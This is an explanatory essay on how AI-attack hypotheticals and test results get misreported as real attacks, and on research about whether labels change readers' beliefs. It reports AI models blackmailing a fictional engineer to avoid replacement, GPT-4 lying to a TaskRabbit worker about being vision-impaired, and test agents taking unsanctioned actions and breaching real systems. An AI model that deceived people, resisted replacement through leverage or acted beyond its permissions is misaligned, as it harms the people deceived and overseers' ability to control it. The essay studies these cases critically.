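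The August report documents real events. A single unsanctioned action outside the test would have been enough to establish a test incident. The 122 runs help estimate how often such behaviour occurs under similar conditions. About 8% of them included at least one unsanctioned action. Some runs included more than one of the 19 actions, so dividing 19 by 122 would overstate this share. An unsanctioned action need not cause harm, so the number of actions does not establish the number of victims.

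The September result, by contrast, includes no real-world incidents. It is evidence of what the model could do in the simulation and would do unprompted. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), nobody had asked the model for the attack, the targets were outside its task, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 6.3% of runs.

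Neither finding shows that a criminal group or a state has carried out such an attack. Both concern AI systems that went beyond their instructions, whereas a criminal would instruct the system to attack. The 29.2% is therefore a poor estimate of a criminal's chance of success, and could be too low or too high. A model might succeed more often if someone asked for the attack and helped with it. But a criminal would have to get around the safeguards that the testers switched off, and then succeed against real people and systems.

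The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence of capability than the simulation, because the agents reached a real company's production systems. But most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR reports that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it. Criminals do not have that model, and few could afford to run tens of thousands of agents at once. A state might have the money, but the breach is not evidence that any state has tried such an attack.

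Test incidents also provide little information about attackers' motives. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, so they had no reason to demand a ransom or stay hidden in the network for months, as criminals or spies might. The documentation of GTG-1002 has gaps, but the case is more informative about motive because the people who chose the targets intended to spy on them.

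## How have hypotheticals and demonstrations come to be reported as real attacks?

Four well-known stories about dangerous AI each began as a thought experiment, a laboratory prototype or a test. People retelling them left this out, at a different point in each case.

These cases show how the confusion can arise, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because they are well known partly for having caused it. An estimate would also have to count the reports that readers understood correctly.

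| What happened | The version that spread | Where the qualification disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| A US Air Force officer described a thought experiment (May 2023) | A drone killed its operator in a simulation | In the speech, by the officer's own account |
| Researchers helped GPT-4 get a hired worker to solve CAPTCHAs (published March 2023) | GPT-4 had the idea of hiring someone and did it alone | In the developer's summary |
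| A security company found a ransomware prototype (August 2025) | Criminals had begun to use AI-powered ransomware | In the title of the announcement |
| AI models blackmailed fictional people in constructed tests (June 2025) | AI models resort to blackmail when threatened | In news headlines |

### The drone that killed its operator

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body, held a conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) is the Society's report on it. The speakers included Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations.

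Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted the key passage in a blog post dated 1 June. According to the passage, "one simulated test saw" a drone receive orders to destroy missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. The drone had learned in training to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator.

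No such test had taken place. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* reports that Hamilton contacted the Society's magazine to say that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces part of the correction that the Society added to its article. In it, Hamilton says "We've never run that experiment" and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. He still considered the outcome plausible.

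If Hamilton misspoke, he himself failed to make clear that the scenario was hypothetical, and Robinson and Bridgewater may have summarised his speech faithfully. But the Society made the story more tempting to repeat by printing it under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", a reference to the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* quotes this heading and explains that Hamilton's hypothetical example "came across as an actual simulation that went wrong".

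Some journalists then repeated the Society's wording carefully and were still wrong. The headline of PC Gamer's *A US Air Force AI drone simulation* describes the victim as a "simulated human operator", so readers could tell that nobody had died, but they would still have believed that the Air Force had software that behaved this way. A simulation can provide evidence of how a trained system acts, whereas a thought experiment shows only what someone considers plausible. The headline of Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue*, which continues "AI drone attacks operator to achieve mission", doesn't mention a simulation.

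The correction spread fairly widely. Gizmodo Australia and Aviacionline published articles about it, and Willison's copy of the passage now has an update below it. But the title of a Daily Kos post still presents the killing as fact, even though the post reproduces Hamilton's denial.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, test early versions of the model to see whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes one of the tests, and *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the same description.

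In OpenAI's version, the model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should not reveal that it is one and should make up an excuse, then tells the worker it has a vision impairment. The worker provides the answer.

ARC's evaluation team, now called METR, later published a log of the exchange, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*. The log shows how much the researchers had contributed:

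- They told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service.
- They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with a balance of $250 and a fake name, Mary Brown.
- One of them operated the browser on the model's instructions, because the team had not yet built a browsing tool.
- When a CAPTCHA blocked the login to the new account, the model proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

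The worker had solved one CAPTCHA before asking about robots, and solved a second after the model gave its excuse. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before trying to submit the second answer, and by then the puzzle had timed out. The researcher ended the test, and the model never got into the account.

The model came up with the lie without anyone suggesting it. But the researchers had set it up to pose as a person by giving it a false name, and the worker had greeted it as Mary.

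ARC Evals says it allowed this help to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. That is a reasonable purpose for a test, but it makes the result poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone. In the team's later study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), researchers no longer helped agents that got stuck.

The missing qualification here was the human help, which OpenAI's summary had already left out. A journalist could have read the whole System Card closely without learning about the hint or the expired puzzle. Directly after the example, OpenAI did report ARC's overall finding that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at replicating itself.

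Early coverage often made clear that this was a test. The Washington Times (2023) called it an experiment, and Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* repeated the "ineffective" finding and warned that some details were unclear. But Vice's headline gets the order of events wrong, because the worker had taken the job well before the model wrote that it had a vision impairment. A news report in the AI Incident Database claims that GPT-4 "overcame the Captcha", which the log does not support.

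The database's editors filed the test as an incident in its own right, with the worker and OpenAI as the parties allegedly harmed. This is defensible because a real person received a false answer, but it is not a test incident in the strict sense, since the researchers had told the model to hire someone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* lists an article from the Telegraph and OpenAI's report as sources, but not ARC Evals' log. A reader of only those two sources would not learn how much help the model had.

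Some researchers have since described the test more fully. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, contrasts the alarming press coverage with the "heavy human scaffolding" behind the test, noting that researchers suggested hiring a worker and operated the browser. It still omits the expired CAPTCHA, and it says the exchange "proved" the model's competency for social manipulation. That conclusion is too strong for one conversation with a worker who had already accepted the job and helped once. The exchange shows that the model could invent a plausible excuse, but not how often such excuses would persuade people.

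### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. The program sends prewritten prompts to a language model, which writes scripts that search a computer's files, copy some of them and encrypt them.

The title of ESET's press release (2025) contains no caveat. The first of the five bullet points below it describes ransomware that uses AI "to execute attacks", and ESET calls PromptLock a proof of concept only in the fifth. ESET was clearer in a longer article, *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025). It wrote in the second paragraph of the original text that PromptLock "was not spotted in actual attacks".

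ESET found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. The samples showed that the program existed and that someone had uploaded it, but not that anyone had used it against a victim.

*First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* (Witts, 2025) reported on the day of the press release that ESET had uncovered the ransomware "in the wild". Specialists sometimes use this phrase for any sample found outside a laboratory, but most readers would take it to mean that criminals were using the program. ESET also announced the discovery in a series of posts on X, according to *ESET warns of PromptLock, the first AI-driven ransomware* (Paganini, 2025). People can share one post without the others, so a caveat in a separate post is easy to lose.

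ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, adopted ESET's label within a day. The title of its official notice, *PromptLock* (2025), includes "First-Ever Ransomware Leveraging AI".

On 3 September, ESET updated its article to say that academic researchers had contacted the company and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes the prototype, which the researchers built to find out whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from beginning to end, and which they tested "under controlled conditions". It could not spread from one machine to others and had no advanced means of avoiding detection. On 5 September, the news site CyberScoop reported that a team at New York University had created PromptLock.

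ESET wrote in its update that its findings "remain valid" because the samples were still "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". This is true if "ransomware" means a type of program. But a policy reader is more likely to take a case of ransomware to mean an attack, with a criminal and a victim. ESET's text was accurate and its title was defensible, but anyone who saw only the title could not tell which meaning the company intended.

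The correction had mixed success. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), a page from its incident monitor, classifies the CyberScoop story as a hazard because nobody had deployed the program maliciously and no harm had occurred. But on 5 September, two days after ESET's update, Mexico Business News' *ESET Unveils PromptLock* (2025) still presented the program as "a turning point in cybercriminal methodology". In October, *When AI Turns Against Us* (2025), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, used it as an example of how AI "is also being weaponized". Attackers do use AI, as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign shows, but a university prototype is not evidence that they do.

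### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic first described its blackmail tests in the system card for its Claude 4 models. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. "In these scenarios", Anthropic wrote, the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer". The first three words mark the claim as a test result, and without them it becomes a general prediction about how Claude behaves. Willison, who quotes the passage in a post titled *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that it attracted a lot of media attention.

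*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a summary dated 20 June, describes a larger study by Anthropic's researchers. They tested 16 models from several developers in "hypothetical corporate environments". The models had harmless business goals and could send emails without anyone's approval. The researchers then threatened to replace the models, or had the company change direction in a way that conflicted with the models' goals.

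Anthropic's highlights, which beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reprints, include two further caveats. Models from every developer behaved harmfully "in at least some cases", and they did so when it was "the only way" to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The researchers had therefore built situations in which a model had to choose between misbehaving and failing. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model will ever misbehave, but it gives a poor estimate of how often that would happen in ordinary use.

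Three days later, Fortune published *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). The rest of the headline says this happens when the models' "goals or existence is threatened" and attributes the finding to an Anthropic study. It omits that the company was fictional and that the models lacked alternatives. A reader could conclude that threatened models nearly always resort to blackmail, or even that they have blackmailed real people.

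The 96% in the headline is the highest blackmail rate in the tests. To work out how often a model would blackmail someone in real use, a reader would also need to know how often situations like the tested one arise, which the headline doesn't include. If such a situation arose once in every million conversations (an invented figure), a 96% rate would mean about one attempt per million conversations.

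Other writers put the qualification in the text but not the title. Wolf (2025) begins *When AI Agents Turn Rogue* with the general claim that AI systems "get creative" when they face obstacles, and that this might include blackmail. In the next paragraph he explains that Anthropic used "simulated corporate environments", and he later refers to a fictional company. Anyone who read that far would understand that the evidence came from a simulation.

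In this case the source was clear, and readers could find the missing information in Anthropic's summary. Fortune had no obvious error to correct, because each part of its headline can be accurate even if the whole is misleading. An incomplete headline may therefore stay unchanged, whereas a false statement such as Hamilton's can prompt a denial that is itself reported as news.

Headline writers sometimes keep the qualification. In 2026, The Next Web wrote that GPT-6 Astra "ran simulated supply-chain attacks", and Socket's headline about the model's attempted attacks on open-source maintainers ends with "in Testing". Both are accurate, but if someone cut "in Testing" from Socket's headline, it would describe attacks on real people.

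## Do labels change what readers believe?

Many readers of the stories about the drone, GPT-4, PromptLock and blackmail never saw the label that would have told them what kind of event was being described. Even readers who do see a label may not change what they believe. Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly with stories unrelated to AI.

A label might affect what readers remember, what they think is likely and what they want done. Suppose an official reads about the invented attack on Northmere Water under the heading "Hypothetical scenario". The label may help her remember a month later that the attack was made up. She may still think such attacks are more likely than she did before, and so want the government to pay water companies to prepare for them.

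Either change of mind could be reasonable. She might have learned about a real weakness from the scenario, and preparing for an unlikely attack can be sensible if the damage would be large. But it is a mistake if she changed her mind only because the story was vivid.

### Imagined events and detailed scenarios

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine the result of the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Students who imagined a win by Jimmy Carter or by Gerald Ford came to think that outcome more likely. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained how an event might happen, and thought that explaining it created a causal link in people's minds. Carroll proposed a simpler cause: people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, and it comes to mind more easily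 once they have imagined it. The students already knew that nobody had won yet, so labeling the victory hypothetical would have told them nothing new.

Imagining something can also affect behaviour. Gregory and colleagues (1982) asked homeowners to picture themselves enjoying cable television, and those who did were more likely to subscribe when someone later offered it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested scenarios more directly. Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable, but they suspected that people would judge it more probable if the detail supplied a cause. They asked 245 students and 115 attendees of a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Each person saw either the event alone or the event with a cause. Most of the congress group were professional analysts, and many had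 used scenarios in their work.

| Who answered | Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
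| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The estimates are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. The forecasters who read about Poland gave an average estimate more than three times as high as those who did not, even though the outcome they were judging could only be less likely.

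Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have given some of them new information, in which case the others' estimates were too low. Either way, the estimates depended on whether the forecasters had been given a story.

Attack scenarios nearly always include a motive, and a motive, like a cause, can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation to 171 students and asked them to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did, although he could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

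People can make the same kind of error when money is at stake. Students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green to the front of that sequence, which made it look more typical of a mostly green die but also made it less likely to appear. The longer sequence was chosen by 65% of the students who played for real money and 62% of those who played without a prize.

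The wording of a question can greatly change how many people get it wrong. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a problem about a survey of men in British Columbia. When asked for percentages, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack, though the first group is part of the second. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error, and 11% did when also asked how many of the 100 were over 55.

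The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later made this a central criticism of their work. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews his argument that many such biases can "disappear" when people think in frequencies. The survey results support much of that argument, but it is harder to apply to a single event, such as a break in relations between two countries, because there is no obvious group of cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

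### Stories called fact, fiction or fake

Unlike those experiments, the one in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) varied a label. Green and Brock gave 97 undergraduates "Murder at the Mall", a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some read it in newspaper columns, with a bold notice at the top of the first page saying that the story came from a newspaper and the events had recently occurred. For the others, the notice said that it came from a fiction magazine. The story was true and had been adapted from a doctor's book about how people die.

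Green and Brock asked about likelihood (how often stabbings occur in the United States and at malls in Ohio) and about action (whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised). They found no significant difference between the two groups on either topic.

Near the end of the session, the researchers also asked whether the story had been fiction or non-fiction. Of the 95 students whose answers they analysed, 32 answered wrongly or said they didn't know. The label, though in bold type, had therefore failed to produce even the simplest of the three effects in about a third of its readers within a single session.

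Forgetting the label does not explain the rest of the result. The 63 students who remembered it correctly still gave similar answers about psychiatric patients, whether they believed they had read fiction or news. Those who believed they had read fiction estimated that stabbings were slightly more frequent, but Green and Brock did not find this difference among all the readers, so it may be due to chance.

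This first experiment, with groups of 49 and 46 readers, had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so it may have missed a modest effect of the labels. It also had no group that read something unrelated, so if both labels produced the same beliefs, there was no way to tell whether the story had persuaded both groups equally or persuaded neither.

Appel and Malečkar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, added the missing group and a third label, "fake". They defined a fake story as an untrue one that its author had once claimed was true. To check that people understood the labels, they first asked 135 students how trustworthy they would expect each kind of story to be. Then 186 adults from a British online panel read either a version of the murder story under one of the labels or an unrelated story with no label, and then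 answered five questions about how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

| What people read | Readers | Expected trustworthiness (1–5) | Belief that patients are dangerous (1–7) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Murder story, "non-fiction" | 36 | 4.15 | 4.79 |
| Murder story, "fiction" | 40 | 2.71 | 4.94 |
| Murder story, "fake" | 40 | 1.70 | 4.46 |
| Unrelated story | 70 | Not asked | 3.90 |

The labels had a large effect on what the students expected, but a much smaller one on what the adults believed. People who read the story as fiction scored about a point higher than the control group, roughly the same increase as for non-fiction. When the story was labelled fake, the increase was 0.56 points, which was not significantly different from the 0.89 points for non-fiction. The story was significantly less persuasive when labelled fake than when labelled fiction, perhaps because readers became less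 absorbed in it.

An honest attack scenario is more like a story labeled "fiction" than one labeled "fake", because its author never claims that the attack happened. Based on these results, labeling the scenario "fiction" would do little to weaken its influence.

Appel and Malečkar also measured how much people enjoy thinking hard. Readers who scored high found the story more persuasive when it was labeled as non-fiction than when it was labeled as a fake. The label made no detectable difference to those who scored low. Some readers apparently use a label in judging a story, at least when they are told outright that someone has lied.

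A single real murder is almost no evidence of how dangerous psychiatric patients are in general, so a careful reader should have changed her mind very little whether the story was labelled fact or fiction. The similar scores for the two labels therefore don't necessarily show that readers treated an invented murder as a real one. Their error may have been to generalise from one case, which no label could correct. The label ought to make a larger difference for some reports of AI attacks, because the first documented case of a new kind of attack shows that it is possible, which an invented case cannot do.

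Appel and Malečkar cite several earlier experiments in which a story introduced as news was no more persuasive than the same story introduced as fiction. Green and Brock even told readers that the story was a dream, which also had no effect on their beliefs. But *Amazing but true*, a study of story synopses, website vignettes and narratives about relationships and war, suggested that readers rely more on factual stories when they update their view of reality.

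Nearly all these measurements were taken soon after reading. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) tested whether a story's influence fades and found that it grew. The experiment had only 81 participants, so it is weak evidence about how large the increase might be. But if the finding holds for policy documents, an official could be more convinced by a scenario some weeks after reading it than just after, and by then she is also less likely to remember the label.

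### Warnings and corrections

A warning goes further than a label by telling readers to be careful with a text. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, studied stories that contradict well-known facts. An example would be calling St Petersburg the capital of Russia. Readers tend to repeat such errors later when they answer factual questions.

In Marsh and Fazio's first experiment, warning students that fiction may contain errors did not reduce their reliance on the stories. In the second, they warned everyone and gave some students stories written for 12-year-olds, which should have left more attention for checking but did not help either. In the third, students pressed a key whenever they noticed an error, and they then repeated fewer errors, though still some. Marsh and Fazio concluded that readers can check a story's claims but don't do so unless reminded each time.

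Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, found that highlighting errors in a story made readers rely on them more. The highlighting drew readers' attention to the errors, but readers still failed to evaluate them. Putting the invented parts of a scenario in bold could have the same effect, because bold type may make them easier to remember without making readers more doubtful.

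Information that people have accepted often continues to affect their reasoning after it is retracted, even when they remember the retraction well. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) tested whether warnings reduce this effect in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*. They gave some participants a detailed explanation of the effect, which reduced their reliance on the retracted information but did not end it. A general reminder that people don't always check facts before publishing them was less effective.

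Their work is most relevant to stories that have already spread without a label. A reader who believed that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation could remember the officer's denial and still draw on the story when thinking about military AI. The Northmere official is in a better position because she knew from the first line that the attack was invented. But Appel and Malečkar's "fake" label also came before the story and did not remove the story's influence.

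Research on eyewitness memory, in which people see an event and then receive a misleading account of it, is more encouraging. Higham and colleagues (2017) cite a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay, who found that warnings given after the misleading account cut its effect to less than half on average. The warnings removed the effect completely in some studies, but it remained strong in others. However, readers who discard an invented AI attack may have nothing to replace it with, because they have never seen a real one, whereas eyewitnesses can return to their own memory of the event.

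### A labelled scenario and a falling market

A clearly labelled scenario about AI may have moved share prices in February 2026. Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah, on Sunday 22 February. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, describes the essay as a "macro memo from June 2028". In it, AI has displaced office workers on a huge scale, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies' shares has fallen by 38%.

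The financial writer Greenberg quotes the essay's subheading, "Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future". According to The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026), Citrini Research stressed that the essay was a thought experiment, not a forecast. Some coverage dropped the distinction. For example, Invezz's headline for *Citrini research* (2026) said the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%".

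Share prices fell on the Monday. That afternoon, DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the main reason, but noted that the market was already nervous and that the essay's writers had clearly said it was not a prediction. Others were more cautious. Fortune (2026) wrote on Tuesday that the essay had "seemingly sparked" the volatility, and on Wednesday Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it might have been a partial cause.

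The sell-off had other possible causes. *This Citrini Research Article Is Driving the Market Sell Off*, a post on the blog Kelvin Learns Investing (2026), blames the essay but acknowledges that many people were pointing to new tariff threats. Fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year. Earlier in February, the AI executive Matt Shumer had warned office workers about their jobs in an essay that drew 85 million views on X, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

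The losses give some support to the Citrini explanation. Citrini's scenario describes AI agents undermining software and financial businesses, and the blog's list of companies whose shares fell includes ServiceNow and Salesforce, which sell business software, and the payment networks Visa and Mastercard. But investors already worried about AI might have sold the same shares that day without reading the essay.

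An economist could test this with an event study, which compares a share's return with the return that its usual relationship to the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share responds to market moves. If the abnormal losses began as the essay spread and were largest for the kinds of company it described, there would be stronger evidence that the essay contributed to the fall. Even this would not fully separate its influence from that of other AI news that day. The press accounts rely mainly on timing and commentators' judgement, which make the essay a plausible cause but don't show how much of the fall it explains.

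Even proof that the essay caused the selling would not show that its label had failed. An investor who understood that the memo was invented could still decide that such a crisis was a little more likely than she had thought. In a simplified calculation, if she raised its probability by two percentage points and expected shares to fall 38% in that case, she would value them 0.76% lower (0.02 × 0.38 = 0.0076). She might also have sold without changing her estimate, because she expected other people to panic.

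Lichtenberg reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal of the essay, which suggests that at least some professionals understood it was hypothetical. The drone story needed a correction saying that no test had taken place, but nobody needed to tell investors that the events of June 2028 had not happened, so the dispute was about how plausible they were. The selling might also have been worse if Citrini had presented the essay as a forecast, but there was no comparison group of investors who saw it without a label.

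### From students to officials

Most of the participants in the experiments were students, and Appel and Malečkar note that members of online panels tend to be younger and better educated than the general population. The participants most like policy readers were Tversky and Kahneman's 115 professional forecasters, who still gave higher estimates for the more detailed scenarios. But they answered brief questions at a conference, whereas an official may have advisers, weeks to decide and a reason to fear being wrong.

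Statistical training only partly prevents the error. On the survey question about heart attacks, 28% of advanced students who had taken statistics courses made it, compared with 65% of those without training. In other problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that statistical knowledge helped mainly when people could see the simple and detailed versions side by side. A minister's briefing normally contains one scenario, with no simpler version for comparison.

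The stories in these experiments also differ from AI attack scenarios. Green and Brock's version of "Murder at the Mall" is nine pages long and describes the killing of a child. When they rewrote it so that the girl laughed at a clown blowing bubbles instead, readers were much less absorbed. In a later experiment with 258 people and a different story, they reduced absorption by changing the reading instructions, and the story then had less influence on beliefs. A dry half-page about a compromised billing system would probably absorb readers less than either story, and so persuade them less, whatever its label. On the other hand, most adults already have opinions about crime and mental illness, while a legislator may know almost nothing about AI agents before reading a scenario about them, and so may be easier to persuade.

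The evidence is weakest on support for action. Green and Brock's readers only had to mark a scale to favour supervising psychiatric patients. An official who wants to protect water companies has to take the money from something else and persuade colleagues who may not have read the scenario. The questionnaires give reason to doubt that a label will cancel a vivid story's effect on opinion, but they provide little basis for estimating how many budgets or votes such a story would change.

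## Should policy rest on hypothetical scenarios at all?

An official who knows that an attack scenario is hypothetical still has to decide whether to spend money on preventing such an attack. Security researchers argued about such decisions long before AI agents existed. Some think imagined catastrophes lead governments to prepare for the wrong dangers. Others think that if a government waits for documented cases, the first one may be a disaster.

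### The case against cyber-doom

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, has criticised such scenarios for more than 15 years. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), he describes "cyber-doom scenarios" as hypothetical tales in which a cyberattack causes the mass collapse of critical infrastructure, followed by serious economic losses or even the collapse of society. He argues that they are unrealistic and encourage counterproductive policies.

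In an earlier working paper also called *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) assumes for the sake of argument that hackers could disrupt or destroy infrastructure on a large scale, but disputes that society would then collapse. In the 1920s, military theorists such as B. H. Liddell Hart reasoned that modern states were so interdependent that sudden bombing would paralyse them. When the bombing came, it did not bring quick victories, and Lawson concludes that modern societies are far more resilient than many people assumed.

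Lawson also thinks that doom stories push governments towards control, militarisation and centralisation. He would rather governments supported resilience, decentralisation and self-organisation. After hearing a doom story about the fictional Northmere Water, a government might put a military command in charge of the company's network. A government that favoured resilience might instead pay for backup copies of the customer records and train staff to send out bills by hand. The backups would be useful after a flood as well as after an attack by an AI agent.

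Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, argued that officials and contractors had inflated cyber threats without offering public evidence, and compared this with the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Governments may have good reasons to keep evidence secret, but a legislator who is told that it is classified can't know whether it is strong, weak or missing.

Scenarios can also direct attention to the wrong kind of attack. Lawson (2019), in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor*, takes Russian interference in the 2016 US election as a sign that the next attack may look quite unlike a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and may start with an ordinary email. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that such warnings distract from current risks and help Russia by making Britain look fragile. According to *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, an article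 on the Greek news site Enikos, the Washington Post made a similar argument about AI in November 2026, saying that worry about machines with goals of their own distracts from people who already use capable software to attack one another.

### The "day after" exercises

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. According to Ya Libnan's reprint, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the executives expect a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The planning focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress", because executives want to shape the laws that would follow.

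OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of possibilities that are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

Five days later, Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, said the report repeated a familiar script from thirty years of cybersecurity debate. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. He called the exercises a form of "useful fiction", in which a company tells Congress a story it wants Congress to hear.

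Lawson traces the phrase to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In the early 1990s the research organisation RAND turned the idea into a planning method. A 1996 RAND study described a hypothetical crisis in the Middle East in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States.

Lawson names four tactics behind such stories: conflation, strategic ambiguity, appropriation and determinism. The Axios report and the articles based on it contain examples of all four, if these words have their ordinary meanings.

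- **Conflation** treats different dangers as one. Axios discusses agents that escape from a company's test and criminals who misuse a public model as two routes to the same catastrophe, although they call for different defences. Lawson was already criticising the "conflation of diverse threats" in 2011, according to Technology Liberation Front's *Sean Lawson tempers cyber doom* (2011).
- **Strategic ambiguity** leaves a claim too vague to check. Axios does not say how many insiders "many" means, or whether an hour without online banking would count as a "major event".
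- **Appropriation** uses a real event to support a different, imagined one. Axios mentions a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. This theft does not show that anyone could use AI to shut off a country's water.
- **Determinism** presents a possible outcome as settled. A headline in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a newsletter from February, promised to explain what a catastrophic AI cyberattack "will look like".

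Journalists may have introduced some of these faults. The companies have not published their exercises, so outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios themselves are vague or treat disaster as certain. Other outlets also changed the story. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* replaced the South Korean hacker with "rogue AI agents". Axios wrote that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, but NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* softened this to "a serious possibility".

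### The case for planning ahead

A planner can prepare for an event without believing it will happen. Lawson accepts this, citing Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. In a rehearsal, two agencies might discover that each expects the other to call the power company. That would be worth fixing even if the crisis never came.

RAND's exercises had a similar purpose. Participants dealt with an invented crisis and then returned to the present to discuss what they could do in advance. The 1996 study was meant to help DARPA, the US military's research agency, decide which security research to fund. Its value therefore depended more on whether the research would help against many kinds of attack than on whether Iran launched the attack in the scenario.

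Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" over whether to regulate early or wait for proof, and planning alone does not resolve it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They point out that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They still want policy to rest on evidence, so they propose that AI regulation's first aim should be to help people identify and study the risks.

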